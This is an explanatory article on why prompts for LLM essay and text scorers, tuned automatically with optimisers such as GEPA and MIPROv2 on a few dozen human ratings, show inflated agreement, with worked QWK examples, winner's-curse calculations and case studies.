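# Overfitting of scoring prompts tuned on small sets of human ratings

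## How a language model is instructed to score text and how its prompt is tuned

A large language model (LLM) can score an essay when given the text and instructions. A model used this way is an LLM scorer, also called an LLM judge or LLM grader. The scoring prompt consists of the instructions, the rubric and any worked examples that accompany each item. Small changes in this prompt can change the scores considerably, and some programs now rewrite it automatically until the scores match a set of human ratings. The scores often match those ratings more closely than they match human ratings of new texts. With only a few dozen ratings, the difference can be large enough to mislead people who plan to rely on the scorer.

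Language models are used to score text mainly in education and in the evaluation of AI systems. The usual reasons for using them in education are that students get feedback at once and instructors have less to mark (Harada, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025, *Automated Refinement of Essay Scoring Rubrics for Language Models via Reflect-and-Revise*). They are used to evaluate AI systems because those systems produce far more text than people can read. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, had LLM scorers rate e-commerce conversations for bias, toxicity and personalisation. Nosov, Martinović and colleagues, in *Using MemAlign to Improve Evaluation of Traditional Machine Learning in Genie Code*, describe nine scorers that the software company Databricks built to grade the machine-learning notebooks its AI assistant writes. Before tuning, the worst of the nine differed from human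 experts by an average of 0.68 points on a three-point scale.

Closing a gap like that takes human ratings to compare with, and expert ratings are slow and costly to get. *Metric Match* (2026) offers a way to reduce this expense by choosing which few items the experts should label. Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*, list small datasets among the persistent difficulties of prompt tuning. Nosov and colleagues tuned on about 50 labelled examples. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) used 30 annotated samples, 20 for tuning and 10 for evaluation. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) reports a larger set, with 540 items labelled for tuning and another 108 for checking. Harada and colleagues used 200 rated essays for each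 refinement and thought that even this number might keep others from adopting their method.

### A scoring prompt for 30 essays

Suppose that the teachers of a writing course have rated 30 short argumentative essays from 1 to 5, and would like a model to score the rest of the year's essays. Their first scoring prompt might read:

> Read the essay below and give it a whole-number score from 1 to 5.
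>
> 5 = clear position, relevant evidence, convincing reply to an objection
> 4 = clear position and relevant evidence, but a weak reply or none
> 3 = a position with some evidence and gaps in the reasoning
> 2 = a position with little support
> 1 = no position that a reader could identify
>
> Explain the score in two sentences, then write the score on a line of its own.
>
> Essay: (text of the essay)

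This is the seed prompt, the starting point for tuning and the baseline for any gain the teachers later claim. A seed prompt can be much shorter, and the shortest one Harada and colleagues tried was a single sentence asking for a rating of the content from 1 to 6. For a fuller prompt, Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge* recommends including the exact rubric the human raters used and a few of the texts they rated. Rated texts in a prompt are called demonstrations, or few-shot examples. Wen, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *HPSS*, search over eight factors of a scoring prompt, including the criteria and the output format, so even a plain task like this one allows a vast number of prompts.

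### Measuring agreement

To choose between prompts, the teachers need a number for how well the model's scores match their own ratings. An example uses six of the 30 essays, which the model scored using the seed prompt.

| Essay | Teacher's rating (h) | Scorer's score (s) | s − h | (s − h)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
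| E | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| F | 5 | 3 | −2 | 4 |

Exact agreement is the share of the n items on which scorer and human give the same score:

exact agreement = (number of items with s = h) / n = 3/6 = 0.50

Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average distance between the two, in points on the scale, so lower is better:

MAE = (1/n) Σ |s − h| = (1 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 0 + 2)/6 = 0.67

Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) penalises each error by its square and corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

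QWK = 1 − D/E

D is the mean squared difference between the scores and ratings of the same essay, which is 6/6 = 1.00. E is the mean squared difference when one pairs every score with every rating, whichever essay it belongs to. For six essays that makes 36 pairs, whose squared differences add up to 84, so E = 84/36 = 2.33. QWK is therefore 1 − 1.00/2.33 = 0.57. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that the scores match the ratings no better than a random shuffle of them would. (Textbooks usually write QWK with a table of weights, (i − j)²/(K − 1)² for a scale of K points. The divisor cancels and the result is the same.)

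The chance correction matters because a useless scorer can otherwise appear accurate. Chrome for Developers gives the example of a scorer that always answers "pass", which is right 90% of the time on a test set where 90% of the items deserve a pass. In the table, a scorer that gave every essay a 3 would have an exact agreement of 0.33 but a QWK of 0.

Because QWK squares the size of each disagreement, a single score can change it substantially on a set this small. If the scorer had given essay F a 4, a change of one point, and left every other score the same, QWK would have risen from 0.57 to 0.80, while exact agreement would have stayed at 0.50 and MAE would have improved to 0.50. QWK also depends on how widely the human ratings are spread, so values from different sets are hard to compare.

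The measure used to compare a model's scores with human ratings varies. Harada and colleagues use QWK, which is customary in essay scoring. Kleinkop and colleagues use MAE, which suits their data because they average three human annotations for each turn of a conversation, and a scorer may not be able to match an average exactly if it isn't a whole number. The sample code in *Judge Alignment*, a guide from MLflow, an open-source platform for developing AI systems, counts exact matches. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* reports a weighted kappa, exact agreement, the share of scores within one point, and MAE. Reporting several measures is the safest course because the same change can affect them very differently.

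### The tuning loop

With a measure in hand, the teachers can hand the rewriting over to a prompt optimiser, a program that revises a prompt and keeps the versions that score better. The scorer first marks the rated essays with the seed prompt. The optimiser collects the cases where score and rating differ and sends them to a second language model, along with the current prompt and the reasons the scorer gave. (The second model can be the same model in another role, as it is for Harada and colleagues.)

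Suppose the scorer gave a 4 to an essay that a teacher had given a 2. The scorer's explanation mentions only the good evidence, but the essay's conclusion contradicts its opening. The second model might add a rule to the rubric that an essay that contradicts itself gets at most a 2. The scorer then marks the essays again with the new prompt. The optimiser keeps the new prompt if agreement with the human scores has gone up and otherwise returns to the old one. It repeats this process until the budget runs out.

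Harada and colleagues ran this loop for ten rounds. In each round, the model received ten essays with its own scores and reasons and the human scores, then wrote a new rubric. They kept the new rubric only if it raised QWK on a separate set of 100 essays. The resulting rubrics had bold type for key evidence, a summary table at the end, and rules that, much like the invented one above, assign a certain score if a certain feature is present.

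Some optimisers write many candidates at once. One method that Kleinkop and colleagues tested has a model write twelve new rubrics, six from scratch and six as revisions, then compares them with the current rubric on the same batch of items and keeps the best. People also run the loop by hand. *LLM-Judge ↔ Human Alignment*, from the documentation of the annotation tool Potato, describes a standard workflow in which a team labels 100 to 200 items, runs the scorer, inspects the disagreements, edits the rubric, and repeats until kappa is high.

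Suppose the teachers' optimiser produces 20 candidate prompts and tries each on all 30 essays. The resulting 600 machine scores take little computing to produce, but there are still only 30 human ratings to compare them with.

### What GEPA and MIPROv2 change, and on which items

In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) introduced an optimiser of the same name (short for Genetic-Pareto) that several toolkits now include. Harada and colleagues' loop is a simplified version of it. GEPA changes only instructions, leaving the model's weights and any demonstrations already in the prompt fixed, according to *GEPA in depth*, part of the documentation for DSPy, an open-source library for building and tuning language-model programs.

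GEPA works with two groups of rated items. It draws a small batch from the first group, three items by default in DSPy's version, and runs the scorer on them with one of the existing prompts. The second model reads the results, along with any written comments from the human raters, and drafts new instructions. Only if the new prompt does better on the same batch than the prompt it was based on does the scorer use it to score every item in the second group. At the end, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average on the second group.

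GEPA uses the first group to write prompts and the second to choose among them, but the two uses are not completely separate. Always revising the prompt with the best overall score tends to leave the search stuck, so GEPA looks for prompts that do best on at least one item in the second group and discards any that another prompt dominates. It then picks one of the remaining prompts at random to revise, with better odds for those that lead on more items. The rewriting model never sees the essays in the second group, but their ratings affect which prompts it revises.

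GEPA averages a score that it computes for each item, but QWK can only be computed for a whole set. The teachers would therefore have to give GEPA a score for each essay, such as 1 − |s − h|/4, and calculate QWK afterwards.

MIPROv2, also part of DSPy, changes both instructions and demonstrations, though a user can restrict it to instructions. It first runs the scorer on items from a training set and keeps those scored correctly as possible demonstrations, along with labelled items copied straight from that set. A second model then drafts instructions from a summary of the training set, a summary of the program's code, the demonstrations, and a random tip such as "be concise". Finally, the optimiser searches for the best combination of instructions and demonstrations using Bayesian optimisation, a statistical method that predicts from the results so far which combination is worth trying next.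 It tests each combination on a batch from a separate validation set. At intervals it scores the best combination so far on the whole validation set, and it returns the one that did best there.

As Opsahl-Ong and colleagues describe it, the original 2024 version of MIPRO drew its demonstrations from the training data and also used the full training data to pick the winning prompt. This is a hazard for scoring prompts because each demonstration essay appears in the prompt with its human rating, and the scorer can copy that rating when the same essay is a test item.

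### Three jobs for one small set

Human ratings have up to three uses in tuning. Some inform the writing of the prompt, because the second model reads them or the prompt contains them. Others form the selection set, which the optimiser uses to decide which prompt to keep; many tools call this the validation set. Testing requires a held-out set of rated items that influenced neither the writing nor the choice of the prompt. In-sample agreement is the scorer's agreement with people on items used to write or choose the prompt, and held-out agreement is the same measure on the held-out set.

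Harada and colleagues divided essays from ASAP, a public collection of rated student essays, into separate sets of 100 for writing rubrics, 100 for selecting one and 179 for testing it. They call the selection set a "held-out validation set", which can be confusing because it was held out only from the writing, and the choice of rubric depended entirely on it.

Thirty essays are harder to divide into training, validation and test sets. DSPy's general advice for prompt optimisers is to put 20% of the examples into training and 80% into validation, which would give the teachers six essays for writing prompts, 24 for selecting among them and none for testing. For GEPA, the advice in DSPy's code is to make the training set as large as possible and the validation set as small as is workable, which also leaves no essays for testing. An equal three-way split would put ten essays in each set, and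 a single essay would then change the exact agreement on the test set by ten percentage points.

Software makes it easy for teams to write, choose and test scoring prompts on the same ratings. If a user gives DSPy's GEPA no validation set, it uses the training set both to write prompts and to choose among them, and logs a warning that this "makes GEPA overfit prompts to the provided trainset". MLflow's *GEPA Alignment Optimizer* accepts as few as ten labelled items, in a single set. The worked example in MLflow's *Judge Alignment* generates 15 items and passes all 15 to the optimiser. The guide then offers code for comparing the old and new scorers on test items, which a team with only those 15 would have to collect. In the manual workflow that Potato describes, the team uses the same labels to review disagreements, edit the rubric and decide when to stop.

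The warning in DSPy's code refers to overfitting, a term from statistics. A scoring prompt overfits when tuning fits it to peculiarities of the rated items that do not recur in new items of the same kind, so that agreement rises more on the rated items than on new ones. This can happen even though the model's weights never change, because the optimiser puts what it took from the examples into the prompt. Suppose the teachers' winning prompt matches their ratings on 24 of the 30 essays, an exact agreement of 0.80, but on only 65 of the next 100. Its in-sample agreement is then too high by 0.15. This excess is the prompt's inflation. Overstatement is the corresponding excess in the prompt's measured gain over the seed prompt. An overfitted prompt may still be better than the seed prompt. If the seed prompt matches the teachers' ratings on 55 of the same 100 new essays, tuning has helped, but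 by less than it appeared to on the first 30.

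## What the gap between in-sample and held-out agreement measures

In symbols, with A_in for in-sample agreement and A_out for held-out agreement, inflation and overstatement are:

inflation = A_in(tuned) − A_out(tuned)

overstatement = [A_in(tuned) − A_in(seed)] − [A_out(tuned) − A_out(seed)]

Inflation matters to someone who is about to rely on the scorer and wants to know how much lower its agreement will be on new texts. Overstatement matters to someone deciding whether the tuning was worth doing. Rearranging the second formula shows how they are linked: overstatement is the tuned prompt's inflation minus the same gap for the seed prompt. Nobody fitted the seed prompt to the rated items, so its gap reflects only differences between the two sets. Subtracting it removes much of what has nothing to do with tuning. (If the teachers wrote their seed prompt after reading the 30 essays, it may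 fit those essays a little too, and the overstatement will come out too low.)

Suppose the teachers' seed prompt had matched 18 of the original 30 essays. Tuning then raised agreement from 0.60 to 0.80 in-sample, a gain of 0.20, and from 0.55 to 0.65 on new essays, a gain of 0.10. The in-sample figure overstates the gain by 0.10, so half of the apparent gain was real.

Medical statisticians have older terms for the same idea. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, call a model's score on its own development data its "apparent performance" and the excess over its score on new data "optimism". They repeatedly rebuilt a model of deaths after trauma injury on samples of different sizes. With all 20,207 patients, it scored 0.815 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On small samples the apparent score was usually too high, but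 it ranged from 0.7 to just under 1, so a single in-sample score can also be too low.

### The same inflation in different situations

The table keeps the tuned prompt's two results fixed and changes only how the seed prompt does.

| Situation | Seed prompt, 30 essays → 100 new | Tuned prompt, 30 essays → 100 new | Inflation | Gain on new essays | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real but smaller improvement | 0.60 → 0.55 | 0.80 → 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
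| Harder new essays | 0.60 → 0.45 | 0.80 → 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| No better than the seed | 0.60 → 0.65 | 0.80 → 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

Telling these situations apart requires scores for the seed prompt as well as the tuned one. If the new essays are harder, both prompts lose 0.15 and the whole gain survives. If the tuned prompt is no better than the seed, the whole gain disappears. Tuning can also achieve nothing without inflating the in-sample score, as when the seed and tuned prompts both match the human ratings on 60% of the essays in both sets.

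Chance can also produce a gap. Suppose a prompt would match the teachers on 70% of all essays and matched 21 of the 30 during tuning, so its tuning score is not inflated. On a held-out set of ten essays, it will match five or fewer about 15% of the time, for an apparent inflation of at least 0.20. It will match nine or ten about as often, and will then seem to do better on new essays than on old ones. A confidence interval around the held-out score shows how large this chance variation could be.

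Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, worked out the same separation for image classifiers. They built a new test set for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, to find out whether years of tuning had overfitted classifiers to the old one. Their breakdown of the drop, rewritten here for agreement instead of error, is:

A_S − A_T = (A_S − A_D) + (A_D − A_D′) + (A_D′ − A_T)

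S is the old set, drawn from population D, and T is the new set, drawn from population D′. The first bracket is the effect of fitting to S, plus any luck in which items S contains. The second is the difference in difficulty between the populations, and the third is chance in the draw of T. A single prompt's inflation is the sum of all three.

Accuracy on ImageNet fell by 11 to 14 points on the new photographs. Recht and colleagues concluded that these photographs were slightly harder than the old ones and that overfitting was an unlikely cause of the drop. The best classifier on the old photographs fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a much earlier one, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. The newer model's lead therefore grew from 26.4 points to 28.2. With AlexNet as the seed, inflation is 10.7 points and overstatement is −1.8.

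In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues traced most of the extra difficulty to how the new photographs were chosen. Recht and colleagues had matched the two sets on the share of annotators who accepted each photograph's label, using about ten annotators per photograph. With so few annotators, some confusing photographs got a high share by luck. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to flipping fair coins ten times each and keeping those that land heads every time. The coins that are kept have the same record as a two-headed coin, but they are still fair. After Engstrom and colleagues took new measurements and corrected for this effect, about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained.

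The teachers could make the same mistake if they gave new essays a quick first rating and then picked a held-out set with the same mix of ratings as the original 30. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) reports that choosing items by how much people disagree about them can produce an apparent advantage even for a human rater who takes the LLM judge's place. The safest held-out set is a random draw from the same pile as the tuning set.

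### Seventeen tuned prompts

Computing overstatement takes four numbers: the agreement of the seed and the tuned prompt, each on both sets. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, report all four for most of their runs. They had OpenAI's GPT-5 rewrite prompts for two smaller models on legal classification, exam questions, competition mathematics, instruction following and the removal of private details from requests. These are not scoring tasks, so the size of the gaps may not carry over to a scorer. Across 17 runs that ended with an edited prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on the validation items and 5.2 points on the test items. The average overstatement was therefore 2.7 points, and about two-thirds of the apparent gain was real. (The validation items served both for choosing the prompt and as feedback to the optimiser, so they count as in-sample twice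 over.)

The average hides large differences between runs.

| Task and model | Validation accuracy, seed → tuned | Test accuracy, seed → tuned | Inflation (points) | Overstatement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearsay, GPT-4.1 Mini | 76.0 → 96.0 | 71.4 → 73.5 | 22.5 | 18.0 |
| Hearsay, GPT-4o-mini | 68.0 → 80.0 | 71.4 → 69.4 | 10.6 | 14.0 |
| Professional law, GPT-4.1 Mini | 81.8 → 81.8 | 55.6 → 61.9 | 19.9 | −6.3 |
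| Instruction following, GPT-4.1 Mini | 57.1 → 71.4 | 42.9 → 66.7 | 4.7 | −9.5 |

On the professional law questions, the test set was clearly harder than the validation set. Before any tuning, the seed prompt scored 26 points lower on the test items than on the validation items. Tuning raised the test score by 6.3 points and left the validation score unchanged, so the tuned prompt's inflation of almost 20 points reflects the harder test items. On the hearsay task, where the model decides whether a statement counts as hearsay under US law, GPT-4.1 Mini's inflation was similar, but nearly all of its apparent gain was false. GPT-4o-mini ended slightly below its seed prompt.

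Mitra and Mahmud also compared prompts on the same 64 hearsay items, so differences in item difficulty cannot explain the results. The seed prompt got 44 items right. After tuning on other items the score was 47, and after tuning in which the optimiser saw these 64 items and their answers, it was 61. This was one run of each kind with an earlier version of the optimiser, but the difference of 14 correct answers between the two tuned prompts, or 22 percentage points, is far more than they saw when they reran an unchanged prompt.

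The paper focused on changes in individual items, which overall accuracy conceals. On the hearsay test, GPT-4.1 Mini's net gain of one item came from seven answers that became right and six that became wrong. GPT-4o-mini's net loss of one came from 17 changed answers. Some of this is noise, since rerunning an unchanged prompt on 42 instruction-following items changed one outcome. Still, two scoring prompts with the same held-out agreement may agree with the teachers about different essays, so the replacement prompt may misscore a student's essay that the seed prompt scored correctly.

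### A code scorer tuned on 15 directories

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a single-author field report, describes a larger gap that is harder to interpret. Its scorer rates code directories from 1 to 5. The tuned prompt reached 80% exact agreement on 15 directories, but only 51.9% on the full collection of 54.

The gap between the two percentages is 28 points, which probably understates the inflation. The description of the collection suggests that the 15 directories are among the 54. If so, the tuned prompt matched 12 of the 15 and 28 of the 54, which leaves 16 matches among the other 39, or 41%, and the inflation is 39 points. (Elsewhere Wahi gives the size of the tuning subset as ten, which would make the held-out agreement 20 of 44, or 45%.) Including the tuning items in a test set always hides part of the inflation.

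The ratings of the two groups also come from different sources. Senior engineers scored the 15 directories. For the other 39, Wahi used a strong model, tuned until its scores were within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average. The drop to 41% could mean that the scorer was overfitted, or that the strong model's ratings differ from those the engineers would have given.

By a rough calculation, errors in the labels could account for around half of the gap. If all scores are whole numbers and no label is off by more than one point, an average error of 0.3 means that 30% of the labels are wrong. If the scorer really matches engineers 80% of the time and its mistakes are unrelated to those in the labels, it would match between 56% and 62% of the labels even without overfitting. The average error on the 39 could be higher than 0.3, because that figure is in-sample: the labelling model was tuned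 on the same 15 directories.

Wahi also reports six rounds of changes to the scorer, each measured on all 54 directories.

| Round | Change | Exact matches out of 54 | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Tighter definitions, to curb lenient scores | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Limits on the score of code that leaks memory | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 | 0.65 |
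| 5 | Limits on the score of code that leaves subscriptions open | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 28 | 0.57 |

Four rounds of edits to the instructions did not improve exact agreement. Wahi then left the rubric unchanged but had the scorer write its reasons before the score, and matches rose from 23 to 28. Wahi's explanation is that a model that writes the score first makes up reasons afterward to fit it, and that a model can ignore rubric text but not the order of its own output.

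That may be right, but the evidence is weak. Each figure comes from one run, and Wahi says that rerunning an unchanged suite typically moved the result by at most one case. The improvement over the original rubric is three directories, and picking the best of six results tends to inflate it somewhat. Capping the score of code that leaks memory can also only help on directories with leaks, and there may have been few of those. Wahi does not give the original rubric's agreement on the 15 tuning directories, so the overstatement cannot be computed.

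Wahi did measure gains on both sides of a split for a different kind of prompt, used by an agent that reviews contracts. Tuning raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases, so the training gain overstated the held-out gain by 0.6 points. Wahi considers this the only result in the report that supports a claim about new cases. But 10.5 points is only two of the 19 cases, and the held-out gain would have halved if one fewer case had passed after tuning.

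### One tuned prompt, five scorers

*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, by Kochelka and colleagues at Charles University in Prague, avoids the problem with Wahi's labels because people rated every item in both the tuning and held-out sets. The scorer rated from 1 to 5 how faithfully a sentence expressed a given set of facts. Kochelka and colleagues tuned the prompt on 540 items with DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview as the scorer, and labelled 108 held-out items after the prompt was final. They then gave the same prompt to three other models, one of them at two levels of reasoning effort.

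| Scorer | QWK, 540 tuning items → 108 held-out | Inflation in QWK | Exact agreement, tuning → held-out (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.776 → 0.755 | 0.021 | 67.6 → 70.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high effort | 0.744 → 0.739 | 0.005 | 66.7 → 69.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 → 0.711 | 0.001 | 65.7 → 71.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low effort | 0.700 → 0.750 | −0.050 | 65.4 → 71.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 0.555 → 0.350 | 0.205 | 54.8 → 48.1 |

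Kochelka and colleagues read DeepSeek's drop as a sign of overfitting. That reading is more plausible because exact agreement rose for all four other scorers, so the held-out set was not harder for everyone. Noise between runs is also too small to explain a 0.2 drop in QWK. Two further DeepSeek runs on the 540 items gave 0.592 and 0.568, so QWK varies by a few hundredths between runs. The size of the drop is less certain. Exact agreement fell by about seven of the 108 items, which could easily be chance, and a few large errors can strongly affect QWK in a set of that size.

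The other scorers' results also limit what kind of overfitting this could be. The final prompt contains detailed rules and eight worked examples, several of which correct a specific misreading, such as treating Czech names in an English sentence as a sign that the sentence is in the wrong language. If these rules described the 540 items rather than the rating standard, any model that followed them should have done better on those items than on new ones. None of the other models did much better. More likely, the prompt states the standard reasonably well, and some of its wording corrected DeepSeek's own errors on the tuning items without changing the tendencies that caused them.

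The way Kochelka and colleagues chose the items may also have contributed to DeepSeek's drop. Most of the sentences deserved a 5, so the team balanced both sets partly by the scores DeepSeek had given with the initial prompt. Choosing sentences with low DeepSeek scores also meant choosing many that DeepSeek had scored too low. Both sets were therefore probably hard for DeepSeek in a way they were not for the other models. Tuning could repair those errors on the 540 items, where human ratings revealed them, and leave similar errors in the 108. DeepSeek's agreement on a random sample of sentences might have been higher and its drop smaller.

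Kochelka and colleagues do not report how well DeepSeek agreed with people under the initial prompt, so the overstatement for DeepSeek is unknown, and its held-out QWK of 0.350 could be an improvement or a decline from that prompt. They must have had most of the data needed for the comparison, since they used DeepSeek's initial scores to draw the samples.

Because of the same gap in the record, the steady results of the other scorers do not show that tuning helped them. Evidence from other tasks is mixed on whether a prompt tuned for one model helps another. In *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), prompts tuned with an earlier DeepSeek model usually helped other models too, but by less. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found that accuracy fell by 1.4% on average when a prompt moved to a different model. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), 31 of 49 such transfers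 raised accuracy and 16 lowered it.

The choice of scorer affected the size of the effect the study measured. Kochelka and colleagues tested whether language models express facts less faithfully when those facts contradict their training. With Kimi as the scorer, sentences based on altered facts scored 0.049 points lower than sentences based on true ones. With DeepSeek the difference was 0.177, more than three times as large, and they write that this alone would have supported the claim that such a conflict exists. They chose Kimi and concluded that the effect was small. The held-out set strengthened the case for Kimi, though DeepSeek had already come last on the tuning items.

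Even Kimi, whose held-out agreement was good, scored true facts 0.35 points higher than the human raters did, but altered facts only 0.16 points higher. That difference of 0.19 is about four times the effect Kimi was supposed to measure. Neither QWK nor inflation would reveal it, because both combine all the items into one figure.

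## Why the best prompt found looks better than it is

Suppose each of the teachers' 20 candidate prompts would match their ratings on 60% of all the essays they will ever mark. The prompts' results on the 30 rated essays will still differ. One prompt may score essays that cite no sources too low, another may score long essays too high, and a set of 30 can easily contain unusually many or few of either kind. The luckiest prompt might match 23 essays and the unluckiest 13. The teachers would keep the one that matched 23, but it would match only 60% of new essays.

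If the teachers had picked one prompt in advance, its score on the 30 essays would be right on average, since good and bad luck would balance out. But the highest of 20 scores is too high on average, because good luck helps a prompt come first. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this bias, known as the winner's curse, for decisions that rank options by uncertain estimates. The bias would arise even if someone who had never seen the 30 essays had written all 20 prompts.

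### Twenty equally good prompts

Take first the case where the prompts' mistakes are unrelated. If a prompt matches 60% of all essays, the share it matches in a random 30 has a standard deviation of

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 30) = 0.089

The largest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The best of the 20 prompts should therefore show an agreement of about

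0.60 + 1.87 × 0.089 = 0.77

although every prompt's true agreement is 0.60. (An exact count in whole essays gives 22.9 matches out of 30, or 76%.) The chance that the best prompt matches 24 or more is nearly 30%, and 24 matches is what the teachers' winning prompt achieved in the earlier example.

Real candidates share many of their mistakes, because they are rewrites of one another and score the same essays. An essay that every prompt gets wrong can't put one prompt ahead of another. Only essays on which two prompts differ in correctness can do that, meaning that one matches the teacher and the other doesn't. Suppose any two prompts differ in this way on 20% of essays. The difference between their results on a single essay is then +1 for 10% of essays, −1 for another 10%, and otherwise 0, which gives a variance of 0.20. Half of that, 0.10, comes from each prompt. The candidate-specific standard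 error, which covers only the luck a prompt does not share with the others, is

√(0.10 / 30) = 0.058

and the expected excess of the best prompt is 1.87 × 0.058 = 0.108, or about 11 points. With 250 essays the standard error falls to 0.020 and the excess to 3.7 points.

The 20% figure is an assumption, but a plausible one. In Mitra and Mahmud's results, between 6% and 35% of test items went from right to wrong or from wrong to right when the tuned prompt replaced the seed prompt. If the teachers' candidate prompts differed from one another on 6% of essays, the excess on 30 essays would be about 6 points. If they differed on 35%, it would be about 14.

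Trying fewer prompts helps less than rating more essays. Cutting the number of prompts from 20 to 10 lowers the multiplier from 1.87 to 1.54 and the excess from 11 points to 9. Rating four times as many essays would halve the excess.

The luck shared by all the prompts has a standard error of about 7 points in this example. It does not affect which prompt wins and largely cancels out of the overstatement, but it can make a single measurement of inflation much higher or lower than 11 points.

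### When some prompts really are better

If the candidates differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their paper, give figures for a choice among three options. When all three are equally good, the winner's estimate is too high by 0.85 standard errors on average. When their true values lie one standard error apart, the best option wins 73% of the time and the average excess is still 0.54. At three standard errors apart it is only 0.07. (A simulation error in the original paper had made the excess shrink much faster, to 0.22 at one standard error.)

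Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, adapt this reasoning to programs that rewrite a prompt in rounds. In each round, the program compares K candidates with the current prompt on n items. For candidate k:

Δ̂ₖ = Δₖ + c + ηₖ

Δₖ is the true gain, the difference in accuracy over all possible items, and Δ̂ₖ is the gain measured on the selection set. The error c is the same for every candidate in the round, mainly because the program compares them all with the same current prompt. If that prompt did better on these items than it would over all items, every candidate's gain looks too small. ηₖ is the error specific to candidate k. The model treats the true gains and both errors as normally distributed and independent. The true gains have mean μ and standard deviation s. The candidate-specific errors have standard deviation e, with e² = v/n, where v is half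 the per-item variance of the difference between two candidates (0.10 in the essay example).

The shrinkage factor h² is the share of the variation among a round's measured gains that reflects real differences:

h² = s² / (s² + e²)

If a candidate measures 10 points better than the round's average and h² is 0.2, the best estimate is that it is really 2 points better. The expected overstatement of the best-measured candidate's gain is

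(1 − h²) × σ × κ + E[c]

σ = √(s² + e²) is the standard deviation of the measured gains within the round, excluding the error they share. κ is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws, which is 1.87 for 20 candidates and 1.03 for four. The product κσ is the winner's average lead over the other candidates' mean level, and a share h² of that lead is real. E[c] is the average shared error, which is zero if the items are fresh. When all the prompts are equally good, s and h² are zero and the formula reduces to the calculation above. The table adds a case in which the 20 prompts' true agreement varies with a standard deviation of 3 points.

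| Essays | s (points) | h² | Best prompt's measured lead | Real lead | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 0 | 10.8 | 0 | 10.8 |
| 30 | 3 | 0.21 | 12.2 | 2.6 | 9.6 |
| 250 | 0 | 0 | 3.7 | 0 | 3.7 |
| 250 | 3 | 0.69 | 6.7 | 4.7 | 2.1 |

Leads and overstatement are in percentage points, rounded separately. In the second row, choosing the top prompt appears to improve agreement by 12.2 points over a typical candidate, but it actually improves agreement by only 2.6.

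The teachers may have chosen well even if the winning prompt's score is inflated. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) separates the winner's excess over its own true value from regret, the loss from not choosing the truly best option. Suppose the winning prompt's measured agreement is 0.77, its true agreement is 0.62, and the best candidate's true agreement is 0.65. The inflation is 0.15, but the regret is only 0.03. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) gives an example with two configurations of a learning algorithm. The second has a larger gap between validation and test error than the first, 0.15 against 0.10, but is still the better choice because its test error is lower, 0.35 against 0.40.

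A keep-if-better rule adds another layer of selection. Suppose a rewrite truly lowers agreement by 8 points. If the old and new prompts differ in correctness on 20% of a 30-essay sample, the standard error of the measured gain is also about 8 points. The rewrite will look like an improvement about one time in six, and its measured gain in those cases will average about 4 points, 12 above the true value. If most rewrites in a loop are harmful, its measured gains will therefore be more inflated than the formula for the best candidate predicts.

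### One selection set, many rounds

The formula assumes that every decision uses fresh items, but most optimisers score every round on the same ones. The prompt that wins the first round therefore enters the second with a score still inflated by luck. Since a measured gain is the candidate's score minus the current prompt's, this inflation makes every later gain look smaller. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. It can block harmful rewrites, but also real improvements. The strength of the effect depends on how much of the current prompt's luck carries over to its rewrites, which the model does not specify.

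Hu and Tang had small Qwen2.5 language models, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, rewrite their own instructions for three tasks. The models had to sort questions into 50 types (TREC), sort bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77), and solve grade-school arithmetic problems (GSM8K). Each run began with a one-sentence instruction such as "Classify the question." In each of 20 rounds, the model received four of its errors and wrote four new instructions. The best of these replaced the current instruction if it scored higher on a selection set of 16, 64 or 256 items. Hu and Tang measured held-out accuracy on 600 other items.

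In exploratory runs, Hu and Tang also scored every candidate on the 600 items. The first rewrite often helped, especially on TREC, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites improved on the instruction they replaced. When Hu and Tang picked each round's winner on 16 items, between 1% and 51% of the winner's measured lead over the round's average was real. The model predicted these shares fairly well across nine settings.

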